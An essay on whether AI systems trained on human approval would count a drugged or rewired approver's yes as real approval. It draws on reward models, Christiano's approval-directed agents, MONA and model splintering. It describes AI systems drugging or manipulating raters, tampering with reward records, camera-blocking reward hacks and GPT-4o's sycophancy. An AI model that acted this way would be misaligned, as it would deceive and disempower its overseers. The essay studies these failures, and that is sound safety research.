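# How a learned concept of human approval extends to rewiring or drugging the approver

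## What it means for a machine to learn human approval

Many AI systems learn how to behave from records of human approval. People mark which of a system's outputs they like, and training makes the system produce more like them. The approver is the person whose approval the system should track. Other writers call this person the overseer, operator or principal.

Suppose that a system of this kind, while searching for plans its approver would accept, finds a drug that makes the approver say yes to everything. The approver takes the drug, hears the next plan and says yes. The training records don't settle whether that yes counts as approval, because they contain almost no altered approvers. An altered approver is a person whose judgement somebody has changed by drugging, stimulating or rewiring their brain, rather than by giving them reasons or information. Whether the system treats the yes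 as approval depends on its learned concept of approval, meaning whatever it has learned that sorts cases into approved and not approved, including cases nobody has shown it.

### From labels to a learned judge

An approval label is a recorded rating, click or spoken "yes" that training treats as a sign of approval. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the standard method, describes the common forms. A user may press thumbs up or thumbs down under a single answer, or score it from 1 to 5. More often, a labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, perhaps adding how strong the preference is. Developers then tend to reduce this to "A over B". The winning answer only has to be preferred to the other one, so it may not be good. AI models now supply part of this feedback in place of people, and Lambert notes that the exact share in the latest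 models is unknown.

Labels cover only answers that somebody has already judged, while a system in training keeps producing new ones. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the labellers. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt x and an answer y into one number, the score r(x, y). The standard recipe ties scores to labels through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

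P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two answers score 3 and 1, the formula gives a chance of about 88% that a labeller picks the first. If they score the same, it gives 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, and no particular score means "approved". Once the reward model is trained, the main system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

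A reward model returns a score for any text, whether it is a soup recipe or a plan to drug the person doing the rating. No labeller has ever judged anything like the plan, but its score doesn't show this. Reward models are useful in training because they can score text that labellers never saw, but Lambert calls the data they learn from sparse for the complexity it has to represent.

Reward models generalize imperfectly even on ordinary material. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 leading reward models could rank answers to suit users with differing preferences. The top model picked the best of several answers 49.27% of the time. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) separates two tests that are easy to confuse. Fresh examples of the same kind as the training data show whether a model has learned those particular preferences, but checking whether its scores remain useful elsewhere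 requires examples with other prompts and other styles of answer. Neither study includes a case as far from the training data as a drugged approver, so neither shows how a reward model would score that case. They do suggest that a good record on familiar cases is weak grounds for trusting a model on strange ones.

Labels can also differ from approval even when nobody's brain has been altered. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, led it to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, and the company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update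 within days. Although the ratings came from real users, the company concluded that the result was not what it had wanted their approval to produce.

### The approval-directed agent

A reward model shapes a system during training. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier described an agent that consults approval at the moment of acting. Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) has two characters, a human named Hugh and an AI agent named Arthur. Arthur chooses each action as follows:

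1. Go through the actions available now.
2. For each one, estimate the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give it if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think.
3. Take the action with the highest expected rating.

Arthur need not actually ask. The rating is hypothetical, and Hugh may be asleep when Arthur acts on it.

Maximizing expected approval can lead an agent to accept a small risk of disaster, as Christiano shows with the example of a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to rate driving onto a bad bridge very low and take off only a little for needless caution. The agent's actions therefore depend on how the approver rates them as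 well as on its own forecasts.

In the easy case, Arthur understands English, and a programmer can explain what "Hugh's rating" means by writing out the question, including any conditions. Christiano suggests asking what he would say after a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions. He added the last phrase because he worried that long reflection might shift the overseer's priorities, but it would seem to rule out the drug as well. Language models have since made this version practical, although they too learned what "normal conditions" means from examples.

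In the harder version, Arthur and Hugh share no language. Arthur contains a general-purpose learner that receives labelled pairs, f(x) = y, and predicts f for a new x. Examples are its only definition of approval. At each time step T, Arthur has a probabilistic model of what it will observe and of a quantity approval[T](a) for each action a. It takes the action with the highest expected approval[T](a), advances the clock, and records the next observation. At any point, Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any time step, though he can leave most entries blank. Arthur updates its model after each rating. Christiano writes that if Arthur is clever enough, it eventually learns that approval[T](a) refers to whatever Hugh will enter retroactively.

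Because of that last step, drugging Hugh can count as winning his approval. If Arthur predicts that Hugh will be drugged by the time he fills in an entry, it predicts a yes, and the procedure doesn't distinguish this yes from any other. The programmer has no language in which to add "under normal conditions" and can only supply more examples. Christiano expected that Arthur would not try to manipulate the ratings, since it acts on its prediction of what Hugh will say. He also listed ways the scheme could go wrong, such as somebody other than Hugh entering the data, and would not have wanted to use it where the stakes were high. He called himself cautiously optimistic that examples can define approval even if the agent doesn't already share a vocabulary with its programmers.

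Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a later version of the proposal, describes a system that carries out 99% of its actions without review. For the remaining 1%, a second learner decides whether to challenge the proposed action, and the human operator scores the action and the challenge only if it does. All other actions go ahead based on what the learner has extrapolated from those few scores. Christiano warned that more sophisticated systems "may find unintended ways to cause the user to express approval".

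### The present approver and the learned substitute

An agent that plans to maximise the evaluation a human will give later has a reason to brainwash that human, because a brainwashed evaluator would give it the highest rating. The appeal of approval-directed agents is that the present human judges their plans, so he would reject a plan to brainwash him before it was carried out. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, compares this with an older remedy for agents that tamper with their own reward signal, in which the agent scores possible futures with its current utility function and so gains nothing by rewriting that function. Approval direction uses the present human's judgement in place of the current utility function. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* gives the example of an agent that considers taking its user's brain apart to extract all the information in it, a plan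 the user will obviously not approve.

The remedy only partly solves the problem it targets. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed and tested a method descended from Christiano's idea, in which the agent optimises only its immediate step and an overseer's approval of that step replaces reward from later outcomes. They point out that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of the approval, for instance by making a human rater think an action will turn out well.

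The comparison also assumes that a real Hugh looks at every plan, but a capable agent weighs far more plans than any human could read, many of them in an internal form that nobody could read. A learned model, fitted to Hugh's past verdicts, therefore rates plans in his place. Demski names trust in this model as one of the two most prominent problems with the approach (the other is keeping up with systems that plan further ahead). The plan to brainwash Hugh now fails only if the model rates it as low as Hugh would have.

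The substitute might differ from the real person when, for example, the approver is drugged, because Hugh's past verdicts on emails and travel plans fit more than one substitute. They fit one that checks whether Hugh, in his right mind, agrees equally as well as one that checks whether he says yes.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested a learned approver in one of the MONA test worlds. In this four-by-four grid, the agent should push a single box into a hole, but it can block the camera that watches the hole and score twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced this cheating at a rate of 91.5%. With exact approval, calculated from a known good policy, the rate was zero and the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the exact approval with two trained classifiers. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour,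 the other estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating, and the difference between them served as the approval. With the best version, the agent did not cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

Heath attributes the shortfall to under-optimisation, which is plausible because the runs lasted a few thousand training steps at most, against about a million in the original work. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how much usefulness is lost by using a learned approver. Its good safety result does not carry over to the drug either, because one of the classifiers was there specifically to recognise the cheat, and a substitute trained on Hugh's everyday verdicts has had no comparable training in recognising approval he gives while drugged.

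### Predicting a yes, classing it and acting on it

Discussions of AI and approval often confuse prediction, classification and motivation, but a system can do well on one while failing on another. An anaesthetist may correctly predict that a particular patient, still groggy from sedation, will agree to anything. The same anaesthetist knows not to classify a signature obtained at that moment as consent. A crooked anaesthetist might know both things and get the signature anyway, which is a failure of motivation.

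We can check whether Hugh says yes after the drug, and more capable systems will predict his answer better. Christiano expected a sophisticated AI to be good at working out what people approve of, so he thought ignorance was unlikely to cause serious trouble. But a system could predict Hugh's drugged yes exactly and still classify it either as approval or as a sign that something has gone wrong with him. Watching him more closely would not decide between these classifications, because both are consistent with everything he will say.

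In the version of Arthur that learns from examples alone, approval is by definition a forecast of what Hugh will enter, so the distinction disappears and a correct forecast of what he enters while drugged counts as approval. A reward model, by contrast, can give a high or low score to a plan that involves the drug without containing any forecast of how a drugged person would respond.

If a language model says, when asked, that a drugged yes is not real approval, that is evidence that its concept of approval excludes drugged assent. It is much weaker evidence that the concept will govern what the model does as an agent with a task to finish and access to a drug. Developers rely on training to connect the concept to the model's behavior, and the connection can fail. Farquhar and colleagues express a similar reservation about their own method, which removes the incentive that reinforcement learning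 gives for multi-step cheating but does not guarantee that the trained agent will refrain from it.

The opposite failure can occur without any fault in the agent's motivation. If an agent reliably does whatever its concept of approval favours, and that concept counts a yes that Hugh gives while drugged as approval, then drugging Hugh is an efficient way to get its plans approved. Training the agent to follow that concept more faithfully would make it more likely to drug him.

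## Why the training examples do not settle the case

### Approval as a bundle of features

When Hugh approves of a plan, he normally says yes, he has understood the plan, he would say the same tomorrow, and his brain is working much as it did last week. These features nearly always occur together, so people use the single word "approval" for all of them and seldom have to decide which feature matters.

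The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that most descriptive labels are like this. His example is "happiness", which covers smiling, answering "I am happy" in surveys, having certain chemicals in the brain, and being a living creature with a continuous experience of life. But a person with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" forever. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where features that occurred together in training no longer do so in a new situation.

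*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates the term with death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay accompanied it. The usual definition became brain death after surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking the next day. A police AI trained on the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The primer calls the solution "concept extrapolation", which means extending a concept to a new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. People could do this for death because they knew why they cared about stopped hearts, but a list of stopped hearts labelled "dead" doesn't include that reason.

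Armstrong shows how a reward can splinter too. An AI system deals with people one at a time, and each person then clicks to say whether they were happy or disappointed with the interaction. The system gets a reward of 1 for a happy click and 0 for a disappointed one. Later, it starts to track whether people arrive in a good mood. This helps it predict clicks and doesn't make it any less clear that the reward is for clicks. Then it starts to track smiles. In its past records, smiles match the reward almost perfectly, so the reward could be for clicks, smiles or some mixture.

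Choosing between clicks and smiles as the definition of reward makes no difference as long as whatever produces clicks also produces smiles. The choice matters when some people smile and leave without clicking, while others are bored and click at random. Armstrong proposes a formula for how much such a split matters. A learner that goes by fit alone would choose clicks, because they match the recorded reward exactly and smiles match it only nearly. Yet Armstrong considers a smile a much more reliable sign of happiness than a survey answer, so the definition that best fits the records can be the worse guide to what the designers wanted.

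### A correlation that lasts while the system is weak

The system doesn't cause any of these splits, and Armstrong suggests extra caution about splits that it does cause. He imagines an AI that works as both police officer and social worker and earns reward when the law is enforced. During training, the law is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the AI. Once the AI is powerful enough to influence the law, it could also earn its reward by removing the laws that people break.

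Hugh's brain is in the same position as the law. A system in training can't drug Hugh or operate on him, so every yes in its records comes from a brain it has left alone. More records of the same kind would not help, because a yes is tied to an untouched brain only while the system is unable to tamper with it. Good behavior during that period is also weak evidence of how the system will behave later, since it would have to win Hugh over in the ordinary way whether it cared about his judgement or only about the yes.

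Arbital's *Environmental goals* has a similar example, in which people press a reward button when an AI puts an apricot on a plate. The designers intend putting apricots on plates to be the only effective way for the AI to obtain the reward signal. A more capable agent has other ways, such as changing the connection between the button and its sensors.

### Two readings and ten thousand examples

A small calculation shows how little the ordinary examples contribute. A reading is one precise rule for what counts as approval that agrees with the training examples. Here are two:

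- **Reading A:** the approver says yes.
- **Reading B:** the approver says yes with a brain the system has not altered.

Suppose that a learner starts with a weight of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, which is odds of 3 to 2. It then receives 10,000 labelled examples, of which about 1% have the wrong label at random. Nobody has altered Hugh's brain in any of them. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

P(A | examples) / P(B | examples) = [P(examples | A) / P(examples | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

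The fraction in the first bracket compares how probable each reading makes the labels. Each reading gives a probability of 0.99 to a label that matches its verdict and 0.01 to one that doesn't. The two readings give the same verdict on all 10,000 examples, so the fraction is exactly 1 and the odds remain 3 to 2. They would still be 3 to 2 after ten million such examples. The examples don't help the learner choose between A and B, but they do eliminate many other rules, such as "Hugh approves of anything long", so the learner may predict Hugh's everyday verdicts very well.

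Now the system compares two plans. The score is the probability that a plan ends in approval, as each reading defines it.

| Plan | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|
| Help Hugh in the ordinary way | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Drug Hugh, then ask him | 1.0 | 0 |

The training examples underdetermine the drug plan's score, because the plan gets different scores under readings that fit the examples equally well. Here the scores are as far apart as possible, and drugging Hugh is the better plan under A but the worse one under B.

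Training a neural network usually produces a single model rather than a weighted list of readings, so the weights on readings A and B are better understood as the chances that the model follows each one. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if, in every training situation, the best behavior for one goal is also the best for the other. They prove that if the two goals require very different behavior elsewhere, and the training method could produce any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

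In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect without making a mistake. A model trained on these labels might learn to predict whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two predictions will match until the model is given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible. It assumes a training method that does not favour any one of the agents that do equally well in training. Real methods do favour some solutions over others, which could make the wrong goal more or less likely. Mistakes in the labels can also affect which goal the agent learns. Random errors count equally against A and B, but if Hugh reliably overrates plans that flatter him, a model that predicts what he will say fits the labels better than one that predicts what he should have said. Friedl and colleagues prove that when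 an evaluator's mistakes are learnable, every agent that performs optimally simulates the evaluator.

In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the training data of language models "genuinely ambiguous" between helping people and making them say that the AI is helpful. It adds that current models are learning to get the thumbs-up. The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update fits that claim, but it is an imperfect guide to whether a model would drug its raters, because raters had been rewarding flattery, or something close to it, while no rater has rewarded or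 punished being drugged.

### Forbidding the drug

The natural fix is to supply the missing example. The developers write up a case in which the system drugs Hugh and he says yes, and they label it bad. Under B, the probability of that label is 0.99. Under A, the case should count as good, so the label can only be an error, with a probability of 0.01. The new weight on A is

(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) = 0.006 / 0.402 ≈ 0.015

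The one example involving drugs counts against a reading that the ten thousand ordinary examples could not rule out, but it does not count against reading C, "the approver says yes without having taken drugs". C fits all 10,001 examples as well as B does, so if it started with half of B's weight, it still has half. C also gives a score of 1.0 to a plan that stimulates Hugh's brain with electrodes until he agrees. If the developers label that plan bad as well, a reading that excludes drugs and electrodes but permits surgery will still fit the examples.

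Soares (2015) describes the same pattern in *The Value Learning Problem*. An early proposal by Bill Hibbard was to train a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then have a more intelligent system produce as much of it as possible. Soares expects the second system to build vast numbers of animatronic figures that look happy. If the designers required real humans, it would drug people. If they also forbade drugs, it would take the nearest route they hadn't forbidden, such as acting directly on the brain's pleasure centres. Each restriction rules out one method without changing the quantity the system maximises.

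Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell to explain why the results are so extreme. A system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. Under reading A, the objective depends on what Hugh says but does not constrain the state of his brain.

Soares illustrates the point with three variables: the number of human-shaped things that look happy, their average size, and how much they matter morally. In nearly all human experience, these things are about two metres tall and matter a great deal, so examples taken from experience contain little information about size or moral worth. The number is highest far outside that experience, where the things are tiny and don't matter at all. Soares warns that even a training set covering every relevant dimension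 its designers can think of may miss some.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* qualifies Russell's claim. The claim is likely to be true when the system pushes the variables in its objective to values that would not occur naturally, but less obvious when they need only reach plausible values. Hugh says yes to ordinary help 80% of the time. A system that needs only 80% approval has no reason to alter his brain, even if it has learned reading A. The drug helps only if the system aims for more approval than ordinary help gets. So the danger depends on how hard the system optimises as well as on which reading it has learned.

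One other interpretation of the labels would remain however many patches were added. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that receives rewards as messages about whether the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that what satisfied people was the sending of the reward, and "no observation can refute that". In Hugh's case, the equivalent interpretation would be "the record shows the label *good*". It is correct about the drug and electrode examples, because the record shows *bad* for both, and it even fits the 1% of labels that are wrong. An agent that followed it would have a reason to tamper with the records and could leave Hugh alone. The result shows that more labels alone cannot solve the problem, but because it concerns an idealised agent, it doesn't show how often real training produces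 agents that adopt this interpretation.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

If the ordinary examples do not change the odds, a lot depends on the starting odds. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general form of this problem with an invented colour word, "grue". In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) explains that a thing is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Until that date, every green emerald observed supports "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green".

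Most people reply that grue is needlessly complicated. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) formalize this reply in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The network might have learned to swap its answers whenever that pixel is another colour, and the training photographs would not reveal this. They propose preferring hypotheses that depend on few features. They prove that, given enough examples, such a hypothesis will carry over to new data if it fits the old data and the two sets are alike in the features that either the hypothesis or the correct rule uses, even if they differ in every other way. The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of available features.

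This preference works well for grue and the red pixel, but not for the drug. Reading A uses only what Hugh says, while reading B also uses whether the system has altered his brain. If the developers intended B, a preference for fewer features favours the wrong reading. The theorem does not apply here because its condition fails. The new case differs from the old ones in the state of Hugh's brain, which is a feature that the correct rule uses.

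Goodman's answer to the appeal to simplicity helps B here. He argued that what counts as simple depends on the concepts a learner starts with. People who grew up with "grue" as a basic word would find "green" more complicated. Likewise, if a learner already has a single feature for something like free agreement, a rule close to B needs only that feature and is no more complicated than A. A learner that has seen only ratings is unlikely to have such a feature, but a language model may have one, because it has read a great deal before anybody rates its answers.

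### What ordinary text adds

The calculation assumed that no altered approvers appear in training, which is roughly true of labelled ratings. *What's In My Human Feedback?* presents a method for separating the preferences a rating dataset can measure from those its raters express. Across seven datasets, a few interpretable features account for most of the signal. For example, Movva and colleagues report that Reddit users like jokes and informality, while users of the chatbot comparison site LMArena tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A dataset can measure a preference only about something that varies within it, and there is no variation in whether somebody has tampered with the rater's brain.

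Audits of the data have the same limit. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that a single reward number combines many properties, including some that correlate with people's preferences but that nobody meant to reward. They found that training on Dolci, a widely used preference dataset, left a model less able to resist attempts to get around its safeguards. Their method looks for concepts that distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones, so that developers can stop a model from learning the unwanted ones. In tests, they planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the data, and the method largely suppressed them. But neither the preferred nor the rejected answers include tampering with the rater, so comparing them would not reveal it.

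Ordinary text, unlike the ratings, can change the odds between A and B. Novels, court reports, histories and medical guidelines are full of spiked drinks, brainwashed prisoners and patients too sedated to consent, so a model trained on them has a detailed description of how people judge these cases. If that text makes B nine times as probable as A at the start, the ratings will leave the odds at 9 to 1, just as they left them at 3 to 2, and all of the improvement will have come from the text. The text should also make C less probable, because people who object to drugging someone into agreement generally object to using electrodes for the same purpose, and a rule that singled out drugs would match their writing poorly.

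However, a description of people's judgements doesn't show which reading the labels were meant to teach. Suppose a new hotel employee's bonus depends on guest reviews. The employee knows that a bought review is no sign of a happy guest, but can't tell from this whether the bonus scheme counts happy guests or good reviews. The employee can't tell from the payslips either if nobody has ever bought a review.

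Ratings of text about drugged consent do not separate readings A and B, even though the subject seems relevant. Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about sedated patients and prefers the one that calls a sedated patient's yes invalid. The rater is sober, and the system has not altered the rater's brain, so A and B both predict this label. The label is evidence that raters like this answer, but it does not settle how the system should count a yes from a sedated rater. The earlier drug example does separate the two readings, because its label applies to an act of drugging the approver.

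Developers could also state in the training text that ratings stand for the judgement of an unaltered person. The model could then correctly report what the developers meant, but the ratings would still fit both that reading and one that counts approval from a rewired or drugged person. Soares anticipated this situation in 2015, writing that a system with a good enough model of humans may already have the information it needs to work out what they care about, and that the difficulty is designing it to use that information in the right way.

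## What approval could mean once the approver can be altered

Before developers can tell a system what its ratings stand for, they have to decide that themselves. "The judgement of an unaltered person" is unclear when the person is a patient whose antidepressant is working. The drug has altered her brain, yet hardly anybody would disregard her opinions because of it. Readings A and B kept the arithmetic simple, but few people would accept either as a rule for every such case. The more serious candidates differ mainly over whether to count Hugh's judgement before the action, after it, or at the end of some process of thinking or agreeing.

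### Five readings

Each of these readings gives a condition for an action to count as approved:

- Recorded signal: the last entry in the record for that action is a yes.
- Later judgement: the person sincerely accepts the action, as they are once it is over.
- Present judgement: the person accepts it as they are now, on hearing what it involves.
- Judgement on reflection: the person would accept it after thinking it over under normal conditions.
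- Agreed change: the person accepts it, and has reached that judgement only through changes to their mind that they had agreed to.

Suppose an assistant moves Hugh's dental appointment to Thursday, and Hugh approves. His approval could mean that he clicks yes, that he is still content on Friday, that he would have accepted the change on Monday, that he would still accept it after a few hours' thought, or that he accepts it with a mind nobody has interfered with. All five are true here, and all five would be false if the assistant had moved the appointment to his daughter's birthday. Because the five meanings agree in cases like these, even thousands of such ratings don't distinguish between them.

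Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give close mathematical counterparts for three of the five. The usual model of a learning agent has one fixed reward function. Theirs has a family of them, one for each state of mind θ that the person might be in, and the agent's actions can change θ. Every step the agent takes therefore has several possible ratings, and the designer must choose which θ supplies the ratings in the total:

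R(step 1; θ) + R(step 2; θ) + … + R(step n; θ)

Later judgement uses θₙ, the person's state of mind at the end, and present judgement uses θ₀, the state at the start. Judgement on reflection uses some θ′ that the designer has chosen as the right one, whether or not the person is ever in it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these three, and find that each either leads to undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best policy. Agreed change is not among the eight. They list as a limitation that people in their model rate actions but cannot directly rate a change in their own way of rating.

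### Six cases

The readings come apart when something has changed the approver's mind:

- Covert euphoric drug: the system slips Hugh a drug that makes him blissful for an afternoon, then asks whether he is glad it did.
- Covert rewiring: while Hugh sleeps, the system rewires his brain so that he permanently approves of everything it does, including the rewiring.
- Anaesthesia: a surgical system anaesthetises a patient who has signed a form agreeing to the operation.
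- Antidepressant: the system supplies an antidepressant that a patient asked for.
- Earlier alteration: a business partner has secretly rewired Hugh to adore him. The system asks whether to transfer Hugh's savings to the partner, and Hugh says yes.
- Honest argument: Hugh is about to turn down a plan to sell his house. The system gives him an accurate argument for selling, and he says yes.

The table shows whether the action in each case counts as approved. The actions in the last two cases are the transfer and the sale, respectively.

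| Case | Recorded signal | Later judgement | Present judgement | Judgement on reflection | Agreed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert euphoric drug | Yes | Yes, until it wears off | No | No | No |
| Covert rewiring | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anaesthesia before agreed surgery | Yes | Yes | Yes, if judged beforehand | Yes | Yes |
| Antidepressant the patient asked for | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes |
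| Approver already altered by someone else | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on "normal" | No |
| Persuasive but honest argument | Yes | Yes | Depends on "now" | Probably | Yes, if agreeing to listen is enough |

The "no" answers for the covert drug and the rewiring assume that Hugh, like most people, would refuse if told the plan. Present judgement depends on what he would say if told, so hiding the plan from him doesn't help the system.

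Anaesthesia is a problem for any version of present judgement that rechecks approval at each moment, because an unconscious patient has no view about the first incision. The patient has to judge the whole operation beforehand and sign a consent form, and that approval has to stand while they are unconscious.

The antidepressant gets "probably" under two of the five readings here, later judgement and reflection. The patient may later judge against the treatment, since some patients come to regret one they asked for. If she reflected on it, she would be doing so while depressed, and hopelessness might persuade her that nothing could help. Reading B from the calculation, which counts a yes only from a brain the system has not altered, does worse than any of the five because it would discard everything this patient approves of for as long as she takes the tablets.

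Hugh opposes selling the house before he hears the argument and approves of it afterwards. If present judgement means his view before the argument, he can never benefit from learning something. Using his view after the argument fixes that, but the same rule would allow using his view after he has been drugged. Agreed change has a different problem, because Hugh agreed to listen but couldn't agree to be convinced by an argument he hadn't heard. Reflection gives only a "probably" because accurate statements can still add up to a bad argument, and Soares warns that a powerful search could find invalid arguments that persuade almost anyone.

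### Judging by the record or by the later person

The recorded signal is the weakest of the five, because forging an entry satisfies it as well as pleasing Hugh does. Later judgement rules out forgery, since it requires Hugh's sincere approval. But it gives a system seeking easy approval an incentive to alter Hugh instead of the record.

The attraction of later judgement is hindsight. People often understand a decision better once they have lived with it. The trouble is that the action can help to choose its own judge. In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy material, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he naturally is or returns him to that state. Bob's ratings depend on who he has become:

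| | Do nothing | Show the material |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

In the one-step case, Bob starts out natural. Showing him the material scores 100 because the converted Bob does the rating, while doing nothing scores 10, so the system converts him immediately.

Letting Bob rate each step as he is when it begins only delays this. Over two steps, showing him the material both times scores −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so converting him scores higher, and each further step widens the gap by 90.

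Later judgement is also the reading closest to common practice. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the standard training of language models on human ratings resembles it, because raters compare answers after reading them. By then, flattery or hidden mistakes in an answer may have affected the rater's judgement. The influence can also be subtle. In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well. The assistant is trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction, and soothing her worries achieves this better than nagging her about vegetables, so she ends up truly satisfied with a diet she had wanted to give up.

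### Judging by the present person

Present judgement protects natural Bob, who doesn't want the material, and it protects Hugh from covert drugging, but not from drugging he agrees to. Suppose that Hugh, miserable after a divorce, hears of a drug that makes people say yes to everything, understands what it does, and wants it. Under present judgement, giving it to him counts as approved. The next morning, the present judgement is that of a drugged Hugh, who will approve whatever the system proposes.

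A designer could prevent this by fixing "now" at a single date, so that Hugh's undrugged judgement always applies. But then the standard would stay the same even if Hugh later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie approves of while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the developers train the chatbot to maximise that fixed standard over long conversations, it may keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them.

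Fixing the date also locks in whatever preferences Hugh has on that date. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to show him the material forever. If he drifted back to his earlier views by chance, the system would convert him again over his objections. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because the converted Bob will ask to stay as he is. Likewise, the rewired Hugh approves of the transfer and would presumably refuse any treatment that might cure him of adoring his business partner.

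A fixed standard also does not remove the incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though his changed self rates every step at −10.

### Reflection, and a few hours at a desk

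If Hugh cooled down after the divorce, he might not want the drug. Judgement on reflection is meant to catch such mistakes, and philosophers have proposed very demanding versions of it. Carroll and colleagues mention Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who is omniscient, and Richard Brandt's, who is fully informed, impartial and "in a calm frame of mind and otherwise normal". Nobody is ever in such a state, so a system can't get labels from anyone who is. It can only predict what the ideal Hugh would say, and no later rating will show whether the prediction was right.

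Christiano worried about a different problem with long reflection, that the thinking itself, or discovering that one is inside a thought experiment, can change a person's priorities. He suggested that he might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He thought the danger was particularly severe for one of his earlier proposals, which relied on what he called a truly outlandish process of reflection.

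His remedy was a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, which is close enough to ordinary life that he didn't expect his values or beliefs to change much. Short periods are easier to predict and leave less time for unexpected lines of thought. He expected people to move eventually to more powerful and exotic overseers, but in small steps, each taken with the help of the assistants already available.

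Keeping the reflection short loses some of its intended benefit. Hugh would probably notice a muddled plan within a few hours, but he wouldn't get over a divorce in that time. He might over a longer period, but that would also allow more time for the drift that Christiano feared.

Much also depends on what "normal conditions" means. The phrase most naturally describes a person's circumstances at the time. But after the partner rewires him, Hugh can sit at his desk all afternoon, sober and undisturbed, and still want to hand over his savings. He would refuse only if "normal" also covered his brain, as it was before the rewiring. For the patient on antidepressants, an earlier brain is the wrong standard if her illness distorted her judgement. Brandt's definition also relies on the word "normal".

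### Changes the person agreed to

Agreed change handles the partner without a special rule, because Hugh never agreed to the rewiring. It also separates the antidepressant, which the patient asked for, from the covert drug, which nobody told Hugh about, and most people would recognise that distinction.

On this reading, if Hugh's judgement counts today and he validly agrees to a change, then the changed Hugh's judgement counts tomorrow. But nobody agrees to their own upbringing, and Hugh's parents and teachers shaped nearly everything he cares about before he could have had a view on it. A designer therefore has to pick a starting date and accept Hugh as he is on that day. If that is the day the system is switched on, and the partner rewired him the day before, agreed change gives the same verdict as present judgement.

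The other weak point is the word "validly". Suppose Hugh agrees to take "something for his nerves", and the system doesn't mention that it will make him compliant. Or suppose he knows exactly what it does but agrees while drunk. To rule out these agreements, the designer needs an account of how much a person must know, how free they must be to refuse, and what state their mind must be in. That account would already answer much of the question the reading was supposed to settle, which is when somebody's yes counts as approval.

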